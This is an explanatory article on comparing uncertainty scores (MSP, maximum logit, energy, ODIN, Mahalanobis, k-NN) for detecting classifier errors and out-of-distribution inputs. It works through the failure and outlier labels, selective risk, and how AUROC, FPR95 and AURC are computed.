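# Comparing uncertainty scores for misclassification and out-of-distribution detection: metrics, benchmarks and hyperparameter tuning

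## Confidence scores and the two things they are asked to detect

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An ordinary neural-network classifier always returns a class, even if the photograph is an unreadable blur or shows something not on the list. A confidence score is a number given with each prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction deserves more trust. An uncertainty score is the same number with the sign reversed. With a confidence score, a hospital could act on the classifier's high-scoring readings of scans and send the other scans to a radiologist.

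There are many confidence scores. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark, reports results for nearly 40 methods on a single image dataset. To rank scores, researchers run each one on test data with known answers and measure how well it separates the inputs to accept from the inputs to reject. Which inputs should be rejected depends on the purpose. The score should be low when the classifier's answer is wrong in misclassification detection, and when the input does not come from the training distribution in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Inputs that do come from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID).

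### From logits to a decision

A classifier with $K$ classes finishes its computation with $K$ real numbers, one per class, called logits. Write them $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The softmax probability of "dog" is $e^5/(e^5+e^0)$, or about 0.993. Logits of 9 and 4 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

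Reading a confidence score of 0.993 as a 99.3% chance of being right is often a mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small increase in one logit into a large change in the output. But an accept-or-reject rule only needs a score that puts the inputs in a useful order, and a score can do that even when it is badly wrong as a probability.

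The rule accepts a prediction if its confidence score $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, and rejects it otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters, so $g(x)$ can be any real number, not just one between 0 and 1.

One common way to pick $\tau$ in OOD detection is to set it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, which requires no OOD data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Papers also differ on the sign of the score. Zhang and colleagues use a score that is high for OOD inputs and count those inputs as the positive class, so checking the direction helps before comparing numbers across papers.

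### The failure label and the outlier label

To grade a score, the evaluator needs a yes-or-no label for every test input. The failure label is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 if they agree. The outlier label is 1 if the input came from an OOD dataset and 0 if it came from the ID one, whatever the classifier answered. Here are both for three inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier:

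| Input | Prediction | Failure label | Outlier label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph of a dog | dog | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | cat | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph of a car | dog | 1 | 1 |

The car counts as a failure because neither of the classifier's two classes is correct. Benchmarks usually define outliers by class, so the blurred dog's outlier label is 0. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the classifier's classes. Blur is a covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not which classes occur, while the car is a new-class shift.

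Suppose one score gives the clear dog 0.98, the blurred dog 0.60 and the car 0.90. This score is perfect under the failure label, since a threshold of 0.95 rejects both wrong predictions and keeps the right one, but it fails under the outlier label because any threshold that rejects the car also rejects the blurred dog. A second score gives the same images 0.98, 0.99 and 0.10. It separates the car perfectly from the dogs but ranks a wrong prediction above the only correct one. The choice of label can therefore reverse the ranking of two scores even when the scores and the classifier stay the same. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* for using the failure label wherever the stated aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes.

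### Coverage and selective risk

Rejecting predictions has a price, and two quantities keep track of it. Coverage is the share of predictions that the rule accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define them for a whole distribution, but on a test set both come down to counting:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number accepted}}{\text{number of predictions}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{number accepted and wrong}}{\text{number accepted}}$$

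The table lists five example predictions, sorted by score. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's score, which accepts that row and every row above it.

| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | correct | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

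At full coverage, the selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate, 40%. Risk generally falls as coverage falls, but going from 80% to 60% coverage raises it from 25% to 33%, because the row that drops out is correct and the wrong one above it stays. A perfect score would have ranked all three correct predictions highest, giving zero risk at 60% coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

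On real data, giving up some coverage can reduce the error rate considerably. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified about 6.5% of held-out images. Using the largest softmax probability as the score, they accepted 78.6% of their test images, and the error rate among those was 0.92%. A user can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both. To target 80% coverage, the user sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores on a held-out calibration set.

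### Six scores that recur in comparisons

All six methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. The first three use only the logits and, in their standard form, have nothing to tune. The other three use gradients or internal features and have hyperparameters, which someone has to choose before computing the score.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the probability of the predicted class:

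$$g(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

Maximum softmax probability is the oldest of the six scores and the usual baseline. Some fields call it "softmax response" or "maximum softmax response".

**Maximum logit** skips the normalisation:

$$g(x) = \max_k \, f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds of classes. If several classes look alike, softmax spreads the probability among them, so a familiar image gets a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine. On CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised AUROC, the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, only from 90.08% to 90.22%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable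 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a softmax score with an adjustable temperature as generally better than the maximum logit at separating ID from OOD inputs.

**Energy** takes all the logits into account and keeps their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy so that it is lower for ID inputs, so the confidence score is its negative:

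$$g(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

Liu and colleagues call the energy score parameter-free, which holds if $T$ stays at 1. In that case, the negative energy equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the MSP. The cat-and-dog logits (5, 0) and (9, 4) have the same MSP of 0.993, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their negative energies are about 5.01 and 9.01. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image has an MSP of 1.0 and a negative energy of 11.19, while a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset has an MSP of 0.99 and a negative energy of 7.11.

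Replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. (FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.) The average AUROC rose by only about one point, and it fell on two of the six datasets. The swap requires no retraining and remains a standard comparison. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, replaces MSP with energy on its baseline classifier.

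**ODIN**, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it nudges every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big), \qquad g(x) = S(\tilde{x};T)$$

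The nudge can raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap. With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula reduces to MSP. ODIN lowered the FPR95 of one CIFAR-10 network from 34.7% to 4.3% when the OOD images were TinyImageNet crops, with $T$ and $\varepsilon$ tuned on held-out images from the same OOD dataset.

**Mahalanobis distance** ignores the logits and works with features, the vector of activations $\phi(x)$ in a layer before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by how much the training features vary along it:

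$$g(x) = \max_c \; -\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

For a given layer, this plain version has no hyperparameters. The full method also nudges the input by an amount $\varepsilon$, as in ODIN, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from many layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP rejected 32.5% of the SVHN images, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5% and the full method 96.4%. So about two thirds of the full method's improvement over MSP came from the parts that need tuning.

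**k-nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption, built into the Mahalanobis score, that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on their own networks' features and rejected it. They scale every feature vector to length 1, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and take the negative distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

$$g(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

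The hyperparameter is $k$. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. On one CIFAR-10 network, their method's average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five OOD datasets, but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two.

### One baseline for both tasks, then separate literatures

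Hendrycks and Gimpel set up both tasks in the same paper. They tested whether MSP could detect both a classifier's wrong answers and inputs from a different distribution. For each task they used AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, neither of which requires choosing a threshold. A later survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD data.

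MSP detected errors and OOD inputs better than its inaccuracy as a probability would suggest. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, it was 95%. Even for the noise to which the digit classifier assigned 91% confidence, the AUROC was 90%, because real digits scored higher still. But for a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper articles, the AUROC was only 61% when the OOD text came from weblogs, which have a similar style.

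The paper is ambiguous about which test examples count as in-distribution (ID). Its general description includes only correctly classified examples, but its image experiments use all test examples, including misclassified ones. Under the second definition, OOD detection metrics penalize a score for giving low confidence to an ID image that the classifier got wrong.

Research on the two tasks soon split. Liang and colleagues asked only whether an image is in-distribution and left the classifier's predictions unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used MSP to reject likely errors and reported risk and coverage on ordinary held-out images. This continued much older work on classifiers that may abstain, which *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces back to Chow in 1957. By 2024, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treated misclassification detection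 and selective classification as neighbouring topics, giving each a short paragraph and confining both to the training distribution.

Jaeger and colleagues count four separate fields: misclassification detection, selective classification, OOD detection and predictive uncertainty quantification, which evaluates the probabilities themselves. Each has its own metrics and baselines. They name three closely similar methods, one from each of the first three fields, that nobody had compared before them. The split also meant that few tests in any field used inputs like the blurred dog, which belongs to a known class but is altered in appearance. With a few exceptions, OOD detection tested on new classes, and the other three fields tested on held-out data from the training distribution.

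## Choosing what the score should detect: wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs or both

Anyone comparing confidence scores must first decide what the scores should detect. Jaeger and colleagues argue that most OOD detection researchers choose a target that doesn't fit their own aims. These researchers usually say they want to catch a classifier's wrong predictions, for instance in medical diagnosis or driving, but they test whether a score can tell ID images from images in another dataset, and ignore whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

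Such a test penalizes a score for giving low confidence to an ID image that the classifier got wrong, but someone who wants to avoid mistakes wants the score to give that image low confidence.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. If a classifier is right on 80% of ID images, its AUROC under the outlier label is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.8 \times P(\text{correct ID outscores OOD}) + 0.2 \times P(\text{wrong ID outscores OOD})$$

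Suppose a classifier labels 80% of ID images correctly. With score A, a correctly classified ID image outscores an OOD image 92% of the time and a misclassified one does so 50% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 83.6%. With score B, the rates are 92% and 80%, and the AUROC is 89.6%. B separates correctly classified images from OOD images no better than A does, so its six-point gain comes entirely from assigning higher confidence to wrong answers relative to OOD images.

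Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) made much the same argument in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* and found a real example. They compared MSP with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, using a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Averaged over four OOD datasets, MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when every ImageNet validation image counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified images counted.

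### Three pitfalls and three requirements

The mismatch between aim and label is one of three pitfalls that Jaeger and colleagues describe, each with a matching requirement. For this one, the requirement is to evaluate scores against the failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong. They also note that the outlier label is vague under covariate shift. It is unclear how much blur makes a photograph of a dog an outlier, but the classifier's answer is still either right or wrong.

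A second pitfall is testing on too few sources of failure. Most evaluations leave out covariate shifts, such as scans from a new hospital, although robustness researchers have built many realistic datasets of them. Jaeger and colleagues consider the term "near-OOD" misleading because it refers to new classes that resemble the old ones, while a known class in altered form is even nearer to the training data. They require tests on a varied set of shifts, including subtle ones.

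The third pitfall is that each field's metrics exclude the other fields' methods. Metrics for evaluating probabilities cannot be used on a Mahalanobis distance. AUROC_f, the AUROC under the failure label, applies to any score but compares scores fairly only if they share one classifier. Some methods retrain the classifier, so each is tested on a different set of errors. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add many easily detected errors and so get a higher AUROC_f. A fair comparison needs a single measure that works for any score and also accounts for the method's effect on the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues choose AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all coverages, although it also has flaws.

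Tests on new classes also need a change in how they treat ID errors. Counting these errors as inputs to reject mixes two abilities, catching ordinary errors and catching new classes, while counting them as inputs to accept brings back the original problem. Jaeger and colleagues propose dropping ID errors from these tests, which leaves correct ID predictions against OOD inputs. Scores A and B above would then tie at 92%, so the new-class test would no longer favour B. A separate test on ordinary held-out data would still be needed to show that B is worse at catching errors.

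### What FD-Shifts found in 2023

FD-Shifts is the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built to meet these requirements. It trains classifiers on six image datasets: wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON17), ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN). Besides ordinary held-out images, the tests include three kinds of shift:

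- corruptions such as noise and blur, with 15 types at 5 strengths, on the two CIFAR datasets
- unseen variants of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal
- new classes, taken either from another dataset or from classes left out of training.

The study compares uncertainty scores including the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the softmax output and the maximum logit. It also computes each of these with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages over 50 passes through the network with random parts switched off. The comparison also includes ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor, which all train the network to produce a confidence value. The classifiers are a small convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The study uses the Mahalanobis distance, another score, only with the transformer.

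The table gives some of the transformer's results as AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

| Training data and test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BREEDS, held-out images | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, unseen variants of known classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
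| SVHN, new classes from TinyImageNet (far-OOD) | 52.0 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts. The baselines, with or without dropout, were best or close to best on everything except new classes. The three methods with trained confidence values did badly on harder data. On held-out iWildCam images with the convolutional network, they had AURCs between 96 and 143, compared with 62 for MSP.

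According to the paper's text, OOD methods led on far-OOD data but lost this lead on near-OOD data, with one exception. The paper's numbers are slightly more favorable to OOD methods, since the Mahalanobis distance also beat MSP on a near-OOD test (fourth row). Still, these methods generally help with new classes and do worse than softmax on altered images of known classes.

Other studies mostly agree. Zhu and colleagues tested 45 classifiers on 8 datasets and found MSP comparable to or better than newer methods. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 19 scores on mixtures of ID and OOD images, counting both ID errors and OOD images as failures. With an ImageNet transformer, MSP had the lowest AURC on near-OOD mixtures (241, against 356 for energy) and the second lowest on far-OOD mixtures. On CIFAR-100, it was close to the best on near-OOD mixtures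 but clearly behind on far-OOD ones (368, against 336 for the best method). The study tuned every method on validation data that included OOD images, which should have helped the OOD methods.

### When the outlier label is the right one

The argument for the failure label applies only if someone will act on the classifier's answer, and often nobody will. In anomaly detection there may be no classifier or class labels, and Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label there. A biologist might also search wildlife photographs for species missing from the classifier's list, in which case a misclassified photograph of a listed species, such as a deer, would be a false positive.

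Inputs with no valid answer are a less clear case. The two labels are the same for the car shown to the cat-and-dog classifier and differ only for misclassified cats and dogs. I think the outlier label matters here mainly if the two problems need different responses. A second reader can correct the label of a misclassified dog, but the car has no correct label among the existing classes, and the classifier may need a new class.

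Even when the outlier label is right, a score taken from the classifier may predict it poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic limitation. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training features, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

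In their clearest example, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy but was then tested on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

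Logit scores can also make the opposite error and reject ordinary ID images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. The classifier is uncertain about them even though they come from its training distribution. When Li, Lu and colleagues used logit scores to separate only these images from OOD images, the AUROC was around 0.6.

A linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features can show how much information the features contain for separating the two. No real detector could be trained this way, since it would need the OOD data in advance. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard near-OOD dataset. Choosing the most useful feature directions for each OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that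 helped on one dataset could hurt on another.

They also examine the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection on most new-class datasets, but it cut accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in the test. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
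- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, however many kinds of outlier exist.

In FD-Shifts, too, measures of parameter uncertainty had no clear advantage on shifted data.

The alternative of modelling the training distribution directly has a similar problem, because even a perfect model of the ID data can be a worse detector than a crude rule that happens to suit the outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example with ID values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density is highest at 0 and falls on both sides, and using it as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating smaller values as more likely to be ID gives about 0.92, because the outliers tend to be larger.

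I think this critique is a strong reason not to expect any classifier-based score to detect every kind of outlier. It is a weaker reason to avoid such scores altogether, because they work on many benchmarks, and Li, Lu and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

One of their examples also shows why the choice of label has to come first. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, as OOD data. With the logit scores, the threshold that accepted 95% of ID pairs also accepted over 95% of the SNLI pairs. This is a very poor result under the outlier label. But SNLI has the same three classes as the training data, so many of the accepted answers may have been correct, and accepting those was right under the failure label.

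### One score for errors and outliers together

A deployed classifier usually makes errors on ID inputs and also receives OOD inputs. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines a task in which the score should accept correct ID predictions and reject both ID errors and OOD inputs. The loss is 0 for accepting a correct prediction, $\beta$ for accepting an ID error and $1-\beta$ for accepting an OOD input. Selective risk is the average loss over the accepted predictions, so it also depends on $\alpha$, the share of inputs that are ID. The user can choose $\beta$ but usually knows little about $\alpha$.

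Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine OOD datasets. The table shows what each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of correct in-distribution (ID) predictions.

| Score | ID errors accepted | OOD images accepted (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| MSP combined with a feature score | 52.1% | 35.0% |

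Energy is better than MSP at rejecting OOD images but much worse at rejecting errors, so the better score overall depends on the mix of inputs. This network misclassifies about 190 of every 1,000 ID images. If 100 OOD images arrive with every 1,000 ID images, MSP accepts about 142 predictions that it should reject, and energy accepts about 168. If 1,000 OOD images arrive instead, MSP accepts about 532 and energy about 486. If accepting an ID error is as bad as accepting an OOD image, the two scores tie at roughly 420 OOD images per 1,000 ID images.

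Which score does better also depends on the kind of outlier. Energy accepted 5% of microscope images of colorectal tissue, while MSP accepted 30%. Of images from classes similar to the training classes, energy accepted 69% and MSP 60%. With iNaturalist photographs as the OOD data, the two scores separated correct predictions from OOD images about equally well (AUROCs of 94.1% and 94.2%), but energy still did better under the outlier label. Scores A and B in the invented example differed in the same way.

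The last row of the table is a version of SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose. It combines a softmax score $S_1$, whose maximum possible value is $S_1^{\max}$, with a feature score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for OOD inputs:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\,\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the ID mean of $S_2$, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no OOD data. For an image with a typical $S_2$, the second bracket is about 1.05, and the ranking is almost the same as with $S_1$ alone. For an image five standard deviations below the mean, the bracket is about 8.4, so an MSP of 0.95 gives about the same combined score as an MSP of 0.60 on a typical image.

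In the table, $S_2$ measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. SIRC, which combines $S_1$ and $S_2$, rejects as many errors as MSP and about as many OOD images as energy. When $S_2$ is useless for an OOD dataset, SIRC relies mostly on $S_1$. On colonoscopy images, $S_2$ alone was worse than guessing, but SIRC accepted less than two percentage points more of them than MSP did.

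### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues take a different approach and keep the two scores separate. An input has to reach one threshold on an OOD score and another on an ID confidence score. Their metric DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring) uses precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct ID predictions, and recall, the number of correct accepted predictions divided by the number of all ID inputs. Combining the two in the usual way gives

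$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct and accepted}}{\text{accepted} + \text{all ID inputs}}$$

DS-F1 is the highest $F_1$ over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage, with coverage counted over ID inputs only, and averages these risks.

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that neither metric can be worse than its single-threshold version, and they present this as a guarantee of performance. But it follows from the search alone. One of the available pairs sets the second threshold so low that everything passes, which gives the single-threshold result again. Five invented inputs show the consequence:

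| MSP | Input |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | ID, correct |
| 0.90 | OOD |
| 0.80 | ID, correct |
| 0.70 | ID, wrong |
| 0.60 | ID, correct |

With one threshold on MSP, the best $F_1$ is 6/9, or 0.67, from accepting everything. If we add a second score made of random numbers, its lowest value falls on the OOD input or the wrong prediction two times in five. A threshold just above that value removes the input and raises $F_1$ to at least 0.75. Otherwise the search leaves the second score unused and $F_1$ stays at 0.67. Noise can therefore raise the best $F_1$ but never lower it. This would also hold on a test set of thousands of images, though the gain would be much smaller.

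On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD data, a score called Gram had an $F_1$ of 53.2% alone and a DS-F1 of 67.4% when paired with MSP. MSP alone also had 67.4%, so Gram added nothing. In the main comparison, the best second score improved on MSP alone by about 0.3 points on near-OOD data and 2.1 points on far-OOD data. With the ImageNet transformer, the gains were below 0.6 points.

Li, Sha and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing the thresholds on validation data. They used CIFAR-10 as the validation OOD set and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as the test OOD set. Their OOD score was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values.

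| Rule | $F_1$, thresholds chosen on validation data | $F_1$, thresholds chosen on test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

When the thresholds are chosen on validation data, using both scores still beats ReAct by 1.1 points. This is some evidence for combining scores, though it comes from a single pair of OOD datasets. But choosing the thresholds on the test data raised the combined rule's result by 5.9 points, far more than adding the second score did. DS-F1 as defined is therefore a best case that users shouldn't expect to reach.

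By definition, swapping the roles of the two scores cannot change DS-F1, because an input has to pass both thresholds. Yet the reported near-OOD result is 67.5% with MSP as the ID score and ViM (a score that combines logits and features) as the OOD score, and 47.3% with the roles swapped. The calculation probably departs from the definition, so it would be worth recomputing DS-F1 before relying on it.

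### A rule for matching the label to the purpose

If someone will act on the classifier's answers, the failure label is the right choice, and the test data should include ordinary held-out data, covariate shifts and new classes. Where both errors and outliers are likely, evaluators should state the assumed proportion and severity of each, because these can change which score performs best. If the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs whatever the classifier answers, the outlier label is the right choice, and the comparison should include detectors that don't depend on the classifier. If errors and outliers need different responses, evaluators should report results for each separately and choose any thresholds on validation data.

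## Computing AUROC, false-positive rate at 95% recall and precision-recall area

A metric summarizes the scores and labels of all test inputs in a single number. The usual choices are AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve). The calculation is the same for both labels, except that the failure label uses correct predictions in place of ID inputs and wrong predictions in place of OOD inputs.

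Two invented detectors, A and B, show how the metrics differ. Each scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, with no ties. Here are the images in order of confidence:

| Detector | From highest confidence to lowest |
| --- | --- |
| A | 18 ID, then 20 OOD, then 2 ID |
| B | 5 ID, then 8 OOD, then 15 ID, then 12 OOD |

### AUROC: counting pairs

AUROC compares every ID input with every OOD input. A pair counts 1 if the ID input has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs:

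$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{ID}}\,n_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_{i \in \text{ID}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{OOD}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[g_i > g_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[g_i = g_j]\Big)$$

The example has 400 pairs. With A, 18 ID images outscore all 20 OOD images, which makes 360 correct pairs and an AUROC of 0.90. With B, 5 ID images outscore all 20 OOD images and the other 15 outscore 12 of them. That makes 100 + 180 = 280 correct pairs and an AUROC of 0.70.

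Comparing pairs one by one is slow for large test sets, but ranks give the same answer. Number all the inputs from 1 for the lowest score upwards, give tied inputs their average rank, and add up the ranks of the ID inputs to get $R$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - n_{\text{ID}}(n_{\text{ID}}+1)/2}{n_{\text{ID}}\,n_{\text{OOD}}}$$

For A, the ID images have ranks 1, 2 and 23 to 40, so $R$ is 570. Subtracting 210 leaves the same 360 pairs.

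A third method, which gives AUROC its name, is to compute the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every threshold. Jaeger and colleagues compute the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives ties half credit. This matters because a detector that assigns every input the same score should get 0.5. Code that breaks ties by position in the file could give it 1.0 if the ID inputs come first.

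### FPR95: a single threshold

FPR95 uses only one point on the ROC curve. The evaluator finds the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs, then counts the OOD inputs that pass it:

$$\tau_{95} = \max\Big\{\tau : \tfrac{1}{n_{\text{ID}}}\textstyle\sum_{i \in \text{ID}}\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau] \ge 0.95\Big\}, \qquad \text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_{j \in \text{OOD}}\mathbf{1}[g_j \ge \tau_{95}]$$

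Inputs tied at the threshold all pass together, so the rule can accept more than 95% of the ID inputs.

With 20 ID images, the threshold for 95% recall is the 19th highest ID score. Under A, every OOD image scores above this threshold, so FPR95 is 100%. Under B, 8 of the 20 OOD images do, so FPR95 is 40%. B therefore has the better FPR95, even though A has the better AUROC.

A random score accepts about 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, so A's FPR95 is worse than chance. The two ID images at the bottom of A's list cause this. At a threshold that accepts 90% of ID images, A accepts no OOD images, while B still accepts 40%. A is therefore the better choice for a user who can tolerate rejecting 10% of ID images.

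The same pattern occurs with real scores. Liang and colleagues tested MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 84.3% for images of Gaussian noise and 72.8% for iSUN, a set of scene photographs, but its FPR95 was worse for the noise, at 99.2% compared with 82.7%. MSP separated the noise from CIFAR-100 better overall, yet almost every noise image scored higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-100 images.

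A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore be nearly useless at high ID acceptance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on synthetic networks of linked nodes. One detector had an AUROC of 61.1% on nodes from new classes but accepted 91.6% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes, barely better than chance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in the surroundings of trained agents, found that AUROC, FPR95 and detection delay disagreed in its harder settings. It recommends choosing a detector by the metric that matters most in use.

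### Which class is positive?

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive inputs that the detector finds. The definition of FPR95 above counts ID inputs as positive. If OOD inputs are positive instead, the threshold must be set so that the detector rejects 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are the ID inputs it also rejects.

In the example, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images means rejecting 2 of the 20 ID images with A and 15 with B. The order of the detectors reverses:

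| Metric | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, either convention | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| FPR95 with ID positive: OOD images accepted | 100% | 40% |
| FPR95 with OOD positive: ID images rejected | 10% | 75% |

Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered and every incorrectly ordered pair stays incorrectly ordered. FPR95 does change, because the two conventions for which class is positive use different points on the ROC curve.

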